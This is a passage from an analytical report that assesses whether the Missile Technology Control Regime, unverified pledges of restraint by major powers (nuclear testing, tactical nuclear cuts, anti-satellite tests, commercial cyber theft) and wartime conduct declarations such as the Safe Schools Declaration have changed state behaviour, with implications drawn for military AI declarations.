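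The Condor II missile project ended only after the regime's members began to enforce their promises. At a meeting in Rome in September 1988, they stressed the need to restrain the project. The United States pressed Italy and West Germany to improve their export controls and helped them do so. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990. Bowen attributes this largely to the members' embargo and American diplomatic pressure.

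Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, a security scholar, is more sceptical in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, the Arms Control Association's review of the regime's first twenty years. Sidhu thinks Argentina's decision owed at least as much to political change at home and a calmer region. Egypt had made peace with Israel and was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq left to pursue its own missiles, and it took a war and years of UN inspections to dismantle that programme.

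Without the regime, the outcome would probably have differed among the three partners. Iraq clearly still wanted missiles, and when the embargo closed one route, it took another. Egypt also remained interested, since it obtained Scud technology and spare parts from North Korea in 1996. Argentina might eventually have given up Condor II anyway, but it would have had less reason to do so in 1990 if European parts had still been arriving. The regime's effect is also hard to separate from that of American pressure. Washington could refuse its own exports without any agreement, but Condor II depended on European suppliers, and the MTCR gave Washington a promise it could press their governments to keep.

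Brazil provides better evidence that the regime changed a member's conduct. France had argued that the MTCR should not prevent exports to space programmes it considered peaceful. The Bush administration nevertheless persuaded Paris not to approve the transfer of rocket engine technology to Brazil and India, so France gave up exports that its own policy would have allowed. According to Bowen, the embargo nearly halted work on Brazil's satellite launcher, even though Brazil had reportedly obtained some guidance technology on the black market. Brazil joined the regime in 1995 after abandoning its military missile programmes, and the members let it keep the launcher and import technology for it. Critics in Washington complained that the MTCR was becoming a "missile supermarket". Brazil's military programmes might have ended without the embargo, because President Collor favoured non-proliferation.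 But Brazil never stopped wanting the launcher, which would almost certainly have progressed faster if there had been no embargo.

Israel had been supplying South Africa with rocket technology. The United States threatened Israeli firms with sanctions until Israel agreed to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and it imposed two-year sanctions on Armscor, the South African state arms company. South Africa then ended its space launcher programme, partly to calm fears that it was building missiles and partly because it could not compete with established launchers. Around the same time, it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which removed its main military reason for a long-range missile. The programme would probably have ended anyway, though perhaps later. American sanctions law contributed more to its end than any voluntary restraint by South Africa's suppliers.

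### Other successes credited to the regime

Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, gives a longer list of successes but concedes that outside events helped virtually all of them. Spector argues that the MTCR gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when those events created an opening. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, also describe the regime as a contributing factor. The table lists four of the cases credited to the MTCR, alongside other explanations reported in these articles and by Bowen, Sidhu and CSIS.

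| Case | Credited result | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Dropped a satellite launcher with military potential in 1990 | US officials had argued that launchers were a poor investment; Taiwan later built advanced cruise missiles |
| South Korea | Limited the range of its missiles | A bilateral deal with Washington had already set a limit of 180 km in 1979, so the MTCR's 300 km was a relaxation |
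| Eastern Europe | Several states scrapped Soviet-made missiles | The missiles were ageing, and the governments wanted to join NATO and the EU |
| Libya | Agreed in 2003 to eliminate its Category I missiles | Domestic politics had changed, and Libya had not finished the job when its regime fell in 2011 |

One of the successes Spector credits to the regime, China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan, may not have been a success. Karp, in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, his appraisal for the regime's twenty-fifth anniversary, reports that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993, and Sidhu records shipments of both types.

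The regime slowed India's missile programme but could not stop it. Russia had agreed to sell India rocket engines together with the technology to make them. The United States made Russia's access to the commercial launch market and the international space station depend on changing the deal, and in 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology. According to later reports, 60 to 80 per cent of the transfers to India were completed anyway. Bowen believes that India would have progressed much further without the embargo. Sidhu replies that the embargo strengthened the case for self-reliance, which Indian officials cited as a reason for developing components at home. Both may be right. India tested its Prithvi missile in 1988 and its Agni in 1989, so it must have begun both projects before the MTCR was formed in 1987. Foreign controls could still have helped the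 programme keep its funding.

### What the data show

Case histories favour dramatic cancellations, so a statistical comparison is a useful check. The strongest is *Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley 2008), which follows 119 countries from 1967 to 1997. It found that a country became more likely to acquire ballistic missiles as more of its neighbours had them. Rivals' anti-aircraft missiles also made acquisition more likely, because ballistic missiles could get past defences that might stop aircraft. International norms arising from the Missile Technology Control Regime made countries less likely to acquire ballistic missiles, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours that had them.

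In *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime*, an undergraduate research paper from the University of Pennsylvania, Knox (2017) listed all the ballistic missiles that states possessed as of May 2017 and examined how they had spread over time, globally and by region. Knox concludes that the regime slowed proliferation and kept new missile powers to relatively basic designs. Knox also finds that members themselves had subverted the regime, and that imported missiles could set off domestic development.

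Both studies point to the same conclusion, but neither separates the MTCR's effect from that of other changes at the time. The Cold War ended within a few years of the regime's founding, and Soviet clients lost their patron at about the time that Western suppliers tightened their controls. Barkley's data cover only the regime's first decade, when these changes coincided. A slower spread after 1987 is consistent both with an effective MTCR and with fewer states wanting missiles.

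Karp's figures also leave the regime's effect unclear. In the late 1980s roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles, and by 2012 Karp counted four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. Karp attributes part of the drop to the regime and another large part to the decline of war between states. Technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because several countries that gave up long-range missiles went on developing space launchers.

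The design of export missiles offers more direct evidence. According to a paper from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2024), Russia developed the Iskander-E, a version of its Iskander missile for export that has a range below 300 kilometres, and sold it to Armenia and Algeria. A maker has little commercial reason to offer foreign buyers a shorter range unless the 300-kilometre threshold affects what it can sell. The rule did not prevent these sales, but it seems to have limited the range of the missiles sold.

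### Where the regime failed

Bowen writes that by January 1993, North Korea was the only country still willing to export complete missile systems in violation of the MTCR. It sold Scuds and the means to make them to Iran and Syria. American sanctions had little effect because the government was already isolated and needed the money. North Korea's exports later fell sharply. Karp cites an analysis by Joshua Pollack, who gives export controls some of the credit but considers the shrinking number of buyers more important.

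Iran and North Korea went on to build much larger missiles, in part by helping each other. Parts also came from countries that had promised restraint. US diplomatic cables alleged that Chinese-made exhaust vanes for rockets were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. Specialists disagree about how much such imports mattered by then. Uzi Rubin, for one, believes that Iran's industry had already passed the point where export controls could stop it. But the regime's technical work was useful to the UN Security Council, which used the MTCR's voluntary list of controlled items in a binding embargo to define what states may not send to Iran or North Korea.

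The regime had less success with cruise missiles. Alberque and Wright count three states with them in 1987 (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) and twenty-three by 2021, plus one non-state group. The count presumably leaves out anti-ship missiles, because Bowen cites an estimate that more than 70 countries had deployed over 75,000 of those by 1997. Many of these anti-ship missiles needed only satellite navigation to hit targets on land. A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft, so its parts were widely available, and leading MTCR members made the weapon more acceptable by using it in their own wars. In the Middle East and North Africa, the regime has not led states in general to give up missiles of any kind. Erästö and Wezeman (2020), in *Addressing Missile Threats in the Middle East and North Africa*, count at least 10 of 19 states with ground-launched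 missiles.

Members also did a poor job of telling one another about refused exports, and the no-undercut rule depends on that reporting. An Arms Control Association assessment states that 65 per cent of MTCR members were failing to report denials on time and attributes the figure to the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, but this is wrong, or at least unsupported. The GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) examined four supplier arrangements and found that the share of members that had never reported a denial ranged from 45 per cent in one to 65 per cent in another, without naming either. It could not measure lateness in the MTCR because the records gave only the month of each denial.

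A member that never reports a denial may have received few applications, or may quietly discourage exporters from applying, as Australia, France and Japan sometimes did. More seriously, GAO found that MTCR members did not tell one another which exports they had approved. A government that refused an export might therefore never learn that another member had undercut its refusal. A State Department official defended the arrangement as "self-policing" and based on trust.

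### How the United States loosened the rules for drones

The MTCR has covered drones from the start, and large American models such as the MQ-9 fell into Category I. As armed forces came to want them for surveillance and conventional strikes, American manufacturers began to lose sales because of the presumption of denial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States circulated a paper to the other members in 2017 and proposed moving drones below a certain speed into Category II in March 2018. It revised the proposal several times, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not agree.

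On 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration unilaterally decided to treat Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial. The State Department's official explanation, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), presented this as a responsible way to implement the presumption. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy. In January 2025 Biden also gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners.

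The largest step came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. The United States changed its own reading of the MTCR's rules without leaving the regime or persuading the other members to amend it. Because the regime is voluntary, the other members had no legal means to prevent this. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could help justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles.

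The history also suggests that the promise restrained the United States while it lasted. Successive administrations spent eight years trying to escape the rule, and they would have had little reason to do so unless it was blocking sales they wanted to make.

The Washington Institute (2025) argues that Turkey, China and others filled the gap left by American restraint. A US official quoted by Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, said the new policy would stop the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Tom Karako, who wrote the CSIS essay and wants much looser rules for allies, makes the broadest version of this argument. He says US refusals encouraged drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China, which does not impose American-style conditions on how buyers use its weapons. Ukraine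 was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and Karako blames MTCR restrictions for the absence of American ones.

Buyers whom Washington turned away plausibly helped finance its competitors. But Karako does not estimate how much smaller those industries would have been if the United States had sold freely, and governments have other reasons to want their own drone makers, including jobs and independence from foreign suppliers. Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997, and the regime's rules did not prevent it from building a successful drone business. Much of the damage Karako describes may have come from how Washington applied the rules to its own products.

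### When the regime worked

The MTCR was most effective when a few like-minded governments controlled most of what a missile programme needed. Condor II and Brazil's launcher both depended on Western technology that neither programme could easily replace. That control has since weakened. *Missile Proliferation* (Lewis, 2021) counts nine states outside the regime with some domestic capacity to produce ballistic or cruise missiles.

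It also helped that the controlled items were mostly physical. Unlike software, a rocket casing or a propellant mixer has to be shipped across a border, where officials might find it. Even so, smugglers moved missile parts through busy trading centres such as Dubai and Hong Kong. In 1995, Russian gyroscopes on their way to Iraq were intercepted in Jordan.

The numerical threshold gave exporters a limit to design to, as with the Iskander-E, and gave other governments a basis for complaint, as in the dispute over the M-11. It worked less well for drones, because a threshold chosen to cover nuclear delivery systems also covered aircraft that buyers wanted for surveillance.

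The regime had little effect until governments enforced its rules at home. West European firms supplied the Condor II missile project even after their governments had joined, and this became harder to sustain once those governments tightened their export controls. Russia joined in 1995 without comparably effective controls. By early 1997, components and plans for a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres had reached Iran from Russia, although the Russian government denied any involvement.

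## Have major powers kept unverified pledges of restraint?

The MTCR's members mostly agreed to limit what other countries could buy. Limiting one's own forces is harder, but major powers have made several promises to do so since 1991 without a treaty in force. Such promises matter more now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. The two countries have had no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces since February 2026 (Woolf 2026, *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*).

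Major powers have kept some unverified pledges better than others. The five oldest nuclear powers have set off no nuclear explosion large enough for outsiders to identify since 1996, and the newer pledge against blowing up satellites seems to be holding. Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that they promised in 1991–92, though they still disagree about the Russian army's cuts. Countries have been worse at keeping promises to give notice of launches and to refrain from hacking for commercial gain.

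### Short-range nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells. It would also take short-range weapons off its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush said the cuts would go ahead whatever Moscow did, but he invited the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to follow. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

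The United States finished withdrawing the tactical nuclear weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, estimates that the two sides together took perhaps 17,000 weapons out of service, the deepest nuclear cuts until then. Corin relies on figures from Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher, who put the American stock at 7,165 in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. The Russian stock fell to 3,590 from between 15,000 and 21,700. The total of 17,000 fits the lowest Soviet figure. The highest would make it about 23,600, and the difference of 6,700 weapons is larger than the two countries' combined stock in 2001.

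Outsiders could not narrow the gap because the pledges included no inspections or data exchange. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the two sides never agreed on figures and declared only proportions. In 2007 a Russian general said that Russia had cut these weapons by 50 per cent in the air force and 60 per cent in the missile defence troops, but without a starting number nobody could convert the percentages into numbers of warheads. Even the American figures are confusing. The United States promised to eliminate all its warheads for the Lance missile. Handler put that stock at 850, but later documents showed that the United States had dismantled 1,170.

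The main dispute is over Gorbachev's promise to eliminate all nuclear warheads for the ground forces' tactical missiles. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all its pledges, and in 2020 the US government concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by the pledge on ground forces. It cited Russian statements and the army's Iskander missile, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The missile alone is weak evidence, since Russia could deploy it with conventional warheads only. The statements are stronger evidence because several came from officers responsible for the weapons. Russia's foreign ministry had said in 2018 that the country had cut its short-range weapons by 75 per cent and kept the rest in central storage on its own territory.

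That account is now out of date. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving nuclear warheads to Belarus, and in May 2026 the two armies practised mock deliveries of warheads to Belarusian forces, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise* (2026). American policy is moving in the same direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes Pentagon plans to give tactical nuclear weapons a larger role, which officials justify partly as a response to weapons that adversaries have acquired. Congress has also backed a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush announced in 1991. The large cuts have lasted more than thirty years, but both governments are becoming less interested in restraint.

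Sceptics argue that the cuts would have happened anyway. Before Bush's speech, a study by the US military's Joint Staff had recommended eliminating nuclear artillery because it was expensive and trouble-prone, and accurate conventional weapons had made it largely obsolete. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have retired the weapons it promised to dismantle in any case. But the Pentagon's civilian policy staff had strongly opposed the Joint Staff's recommendation, and Bush's cuts went further than the military had proposed. Between the study and the speech, the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet warheads.

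Bush could have ordered the American cuts without announcing them. If the promise itself had an effect, it was probably to give Gorbachev a reason to make similar cuts quickly. Even that effect is uncertain, because the Soviet military had already withdrawn its short-range weapons from most of the republics outside Russia.

### Nuclear test explosions

In his October 1991 speech, Gorbachev also announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) dates the last tests by the other recognised nuclear powers to 1991 for Britain, 1992 for the United States, and 1996 for France and China. By then, states had conducted more than 2,000 nuclear explosions.

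All five countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it is not in force because it still lacks ratification by nine required states. These include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The moratoria are therefore voluntary, though not purely political, since a state that signs a treaty accepts some duty not to defeat its purpose. They also benefit from the treaty organisation's monitoring network, which already operates worldwide and has no equivalent for the other pledges considered here.

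According to the organisation's head, Robert Floyd (2026), the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Above that level, the five powers have kept their promise for thirty years.

Outsiders cannot be sure that states have refrained from very small nuclear tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, the head of US military intelligence said in 2019 that Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. Russia denied the charge in April 2020. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A US official gave its magnitude as 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test,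 Preparations*.

The evidence neither confirms the accusation against China nor rules it out. Floyd's second statement, of 17 February 2026, described two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, both far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear test. The network's data alone were not enough to determine their cause. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of German, Russian and American experts, adds that the events were more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an ambassador's denial, which cited Floyd's first statement as evidence that the network had found nothing resembling a test. That argument overstates what the monitors can rule out. Inspectors could visit the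 site if the treaty were in force, but until then China would have to invite them.

The accusations have put the visible part of the pledge at risk. In late October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) note that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not establish whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. A year later the United States had not conducted a test explosion, but in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, still described the order as a threat.

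The United States would probably lose from a new round of nuclear testing. It carried out more than half of all past tests, so its rivals have more to learn from new ones. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Reciprocity works here as it does in the repeated game, at least when everybody can detect an explosion. It works badly when nobody can, because a government that suspects cheating must either tolerate it or openly break the moratorium.

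Washington has also tried to improve detection. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, set off a conventional underground explosion in Nevada to help it recognise small nuclear ones (NNSA, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no limits or practical steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

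### Launch notices under the Hague Code

States promise much less under the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, adopted in 2002. Subscribing states promise to notify one another before launching ballistic missiles or space rockets, and to send an annual declaration about their programmes. They also promise restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. More than 140 states have subscribed. *The political side of missiles*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation, lists China, North Korea, Pakistan and Iran among those that have not.

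The promise of restraint is too vague to test, and it has not visibly stopped anyone. India subscribed in 2016 and kept testing long-range missiles. The launch notices are easier to judge, because a country with early-warning satellites can see a large missile take off and check whether a notice came first. The public cannot do this, because the notices circulate only among subscribing states.

The United States and Russia have not kept this promise consistently, even though a launch notice is easy to send and may prevent a false alarm. The United States sent no notices in the code's early years because it wanted to set up a separate system with Russia first. In 2008 Russia suspended its own notices and complained that others were not sending theirs. The United States announced in 2010 that it would begin to give notice of most of its launches. The course chapter also mentions criticism of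 Russia for late or incomplete notices. Later efforts to make the code legally binding have failed, and several of the most active missile builders have not joined it.

### Commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The understanding did not cover ordinary espionage, so it ruled out stealing a turbine design for a Chinese manufacturer but not a Chinese intrusion into a US Defense Department network.

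In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that network break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was then reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corruption within them, which may have ended much freelance hacking by officers. The United States had also charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit.

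The effects of the promise and the threat of sanctions are hard to separate, since Beijing probably made the promise to avoid the sanctions. Part of the recorded fall in hacking may also have been a fall in detection, because Chinese hacking was moving from the army to the civilian Ministry of State Security, whose contractors were better at hiding. Still, FireEye saw the steepest drop in the summer before the summit, which fits Simmons and Hopkins's finding that governments sometimes change their conduct because they are about to commit.

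The improvement did not last. In November 2018, a senior official of the US National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and officials said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. In 2021, the department charged four more people over thefts that ran from 2011 to 2018, continuing after the promise was made. China denied the accusations. China also had less to gain from satisfying the United States once the trade war began in 2018.

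American companies could often detect a break-in, but proving that it violated the pledge also required showing that a government was behind it and meant to help a company. Neither is visible in a network log. For example, a thief who takes an aircraft design may be working for an air force, an airliner manufacturer or both.

### Destructive anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test five months earlier, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. More than thirty other states have since made the same pledge. The UN General Assembly endorsed the pledge in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

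No state is publicly known to have carried out such a test since Russia did in 2021. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the pledge restrains states. Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. Most of the other states that joined had no such missile to test. China, India and Russia have not made the pledge, so their restraint cannot be compliance with it. They may be responding to the norm, or they may not currently need another test because each has already shown that its missile works.

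The United States gave up little by making the pledge, for the same reason. It had already shot down a satellite in 2008, and it can still fire an interceptor at an empty point in space. It may also keep and improve the missiles, which was one of the Russian and Chinese objections. Writing in 2024 for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, arms control specialist Simon Cleobury notes that a destructive test would be obvious, but that a country could secretly build up its ability to test and revoke its moratorium later. He also thinks some governments have not joined because they do not want to support an American initiative, whatever they think of the idea.

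### Do visibility and lost military value explain the record?

One explanation of these outcomes is that a pledge holds when others can see a breach and the activity has lost its military value.

| Pledge | Cost to the state | Visibility of a breach | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Low at first for obsolete weapons; higher for Russia later | Low: no agreed data or inspections | Strong at first, then disputed |
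| Nuclear test moratoria | Low for the United States, probably higher for China | High above about 500 tonnes, poor below | Strong: one open test would probably bring others |
| Hague Code launch notices | Very low | High for states with early-warning satellites | Weak: Russia stopped when others sent none |
| Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | High for China | Partial: break-ins are visible, motives are not | Weak: the United States said it did not steal for companies |
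| Destructive anti-satellite tests, since 2022 | Low | Very high | Partial: China, India and Russia have not joined |

Testing and anti-satellite missiles fit the explanation fairly well. So does cyber theft, where the stolen secrets remained valuable and breaches were hard to prove. Russia's pledge on intermediate-range missiles is a case where a breach was visible but the weapon was still useful. After a treaty banning these missiles collapsed in 2019, Russia said it would not deploy them unless the United States did. It fired one at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 and dropped the moratorium in August 2025. Cleobury suggests that the strike might not have happened if the United States had agreed to a mutual moratorium. This seems optimistic, since the United States and its NATO allies had already concluded that Russia had violated the treaty itself.

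The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives suggest that whether countries keep unverified pledges depends less on what outsiders can see than on the military value of what they give up. Outsiders could see very little, yet both countries removed thousands of weapons that their armed forces no longer much wanted. Russia later began to want some of them again. In 2008 the chief of its general staff described tactical nuclear weapons as a restraint on NATO's larger conventional forces, much as NATO had once used them against the Soviet Union. A pledge that was easy to keep in 1992 may therefore be hard to keep fifteen years later, because the activity it restricts can regain its military value.

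The Hague Code is one counterexample to the explanation, because it shows that visibility does not protect a pledge if nobody responds to breaches. Launching without notice had little military value in peacetime and other governments could see it happen, but Russia and the United States both failed to send notices for years. Neither faced serious consequences, and Russia had little reason to keep sending notices when the United States was not taking part.

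India's moratorium on nuclear tests is a more important exception. India declared it after its 1998 tests and has never signed the test-ban treaty, so it has no treaty obligation to refrain. It also had a military reason to test again. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the tests, said that the hydrogen bomb had largely failed and that India needed further tests. Other senior Indian scientists disagreed, but India had conducted so few tests that it would have learned a great deal from another, and it still has not carried one out.

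India has kept its moratorium on nuclear testing partly because a new test would put its civilian nuclear trade at risk. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its ban on that trade in 2008, after India had publicly restated the moratorium. India's restraint is also better evidence that pledges can constrain states than the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, because India probably gave up tests that would have been useful to it.

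Pledges that hold because the activity has lost its value give little reason for comfort, since they mostly record decisions that governments would have made anyway. The 2024 US–China affirmation of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Cleobury counts as a moratorium, may be one of these pledges, and outsiders could not easily see a breach. Most of the measures in the US-led Political Declaration are just as hard to observe, and armed forces want AI more than they did when the declaration appeared. India's case suggests that a promise about military AI will hold under those conditions only if other states offer a benefit they can withdraw and have some way to tell when to withdraw it.

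## Do declarations about conduct in war change armed forces?

The military AI declarations mainly call for armed forces to train, plan and review more carefully, whereas most of the earlier pledges on nuclear weapons and satellites required governments to stop doing something. The closest precedents are therefore declarations about conduct in war, including one from 2015 on protecting schools and one from 2022 on bombing and shelling in populated areas. Both have led some endorsing states to rewrite manuals and orders, but there is little evidence that national armies have fought differently as a result. A US-led declaration of 2016 on exports of armed drones faded, apparently without producing the detailed standards its sponsors had planned.

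### How a standard of conduct spreads

A declaration could eventually influence even states that never endorse it, if they copy states that do. Political scientists call this norm diffusion, the spread of a standard of conduct among states or armed forces. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives an influential account of how it happens.

First, advocates persuade a few governments to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859, persuaded governments to protect wounded soldiers and medical staff, and helped found what became the Red Cross. Once enough governments have adopted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and "cascades". Other governments then adopt it quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. In the final stage, internalisation,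 people take the norm for granted. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

| Stage | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| Advocacy | Campaigns, and early adopters that face pressure at home |
| Tipping point | Adoption by about a third of all states, including those that matter most to the norm's purpose |
| Cascade | Rapid adoption by states with no domestic campaign; governments that break the norm feel obliged to explain why |
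| Internalisation | Soldiers follow the rule out of training and habit, and hardly anyone debates it |

The figure of one third comes from cases such as women's suffrage. Between 1848 and 1930, twenty states, about a third of the total at the time, gave women the vote, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody can yet predict when a norm will reach its tipping point, and they stress that some states matter more than others. France and Britain were critical to the ban on anti-personnel landmines because they made the weapons, while a state that neither made nor used them was not.

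More than 64 states, about a third of today's UN members, have endorsed each of the declarations on schools and explosive weapons. This is weaker evidence of a cascade than the suffrage study had, because the states in that study had changed their voting laws, and endorsing a declaration requires no such change. Cascades can also reverse. The landmine ban was one of Finnemore and Sikkink's main examples, with support growing from 60 states in May 1997 to, by their count, 124 that December. SIPRI reports that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing security concerns related to the war in Ukraine.

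Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from its effect on behaviour. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them, but it kept the mines. Similarly, a new military manual is good evidence that a norm has reached an army's lawyers, but not that it has reached soldiers in the field.

### The Safe Schools Declaration

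Norway launched the Safe Schools Declaration in Oslo in May 2015. Endorsing states promise to investigate attacks on schools, help the victims, try to keep education going during war and protect schools from military use, for example as barracks. The declaration comes with guidelines on military use. The United States endorsed it on 16 January 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Bachta and Pearce (2026) count 123 endorsing states as of February 2026 in *Education under Attack 2026*, which they wrote for the Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA). GCPEA promotes the declaration and also collects much of the data on whether it works.

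Some states that endorsed the Safe Schools Declaration have changed their military rules. GCPEA's *Practical Impact of the Safe Schools Declaration* (2022) lists Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand and Switzerland as having added explicit protection for schools to their military manuals, and Britain and Norway as having changed their military policies. In 2017 Sudan ordered all its army divisions not to use schools. The Central African Republic went furthest with its 2020 child protection code, which makes occupying a school a crime punishable by ten to twenty years in prison (GCPEA, *Use the Guidelines for Protecting Schools and Universities From Military Use*). Other governments have added training or drawn up action plans. Still, of the 113 states that had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2021, only six are listed as having changed their manuals or policies.

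Reports of military use fell after states endorsed the declaration, but the data don't establish that the declaration was the cause. Thirteen of the states that endorsed it in 2015 or 2016 had at least one report of military use over the following years. Across these thirteen, GCPEA found at least 180 reports in 2015 and about 70 in 2020. These totals cover only two years, and some countries had spikes in between. Reports fell in five of the thirteen countries, rose in Iraq and Sudan, stayed about the same in Nigeria and Palestine, and were too few to judge in the other four. GCPEA also made no comparison with states that had not endorsed, so a lull in the fighting could explain the fall.

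Orders do not always change what forces do. After Sudan's 2017 order, the UN verified that Sudanese forces had left at least three schools, but reported military use of schools in the country was higher in 2020 than in 2015. The evidence from Afghanistan is more promising. In 2016 its education ministry asked the interior ministry and the National Security Council to get security forces out of schools, and the number of cases of military use verified by the UN fell from 42 that year to 5 in 2018. It is hard to know how much the request contributed to the fall, but the episode resembles a process that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, in which officials or campaigners use an international norm to win an argument at home.

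The clearest change in operations came in peacekeeping. The UN tightened its ban on peacekeepers using schools in 2017, and by January 2022 GCPEA had found no reports of them using schools since early 2017. In the Central African Republic, the UN mission issued a directive that copied much of the declaration's guidelines, and peacekeepers moved out of schools they had occupied. The African Union's mission in Somalia also handed back several educational buildings. Peacekeepers are easier to restrain than most armies because they are rarely fighting for their own country's survival and their headquarters can simply forbid the practice.

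More recent figures are much worse. Bachta and Pearce found 1,912 reports of military use in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1,000 in the previous two years. The increase does not prove that the declaration failed, since the count includes use by armed groups that never endorsed it, and Bachta and Pearce attribute some of the rise in reported attacks to better reporting. GCPEA's companion website, *Education Under Attack 2026* (2026), suggests that cuts to UN monitoring may partly explain why some other countries reported fewer attacks. But some cases clearly involve the armies of endorsing states. South Sudan endorsed the declaration in 2015, and in 2025 its forces occupied schools in southern Abyei for months, even after UN peacekeepers pressed them to leave.

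### The declaration on explosive weapons

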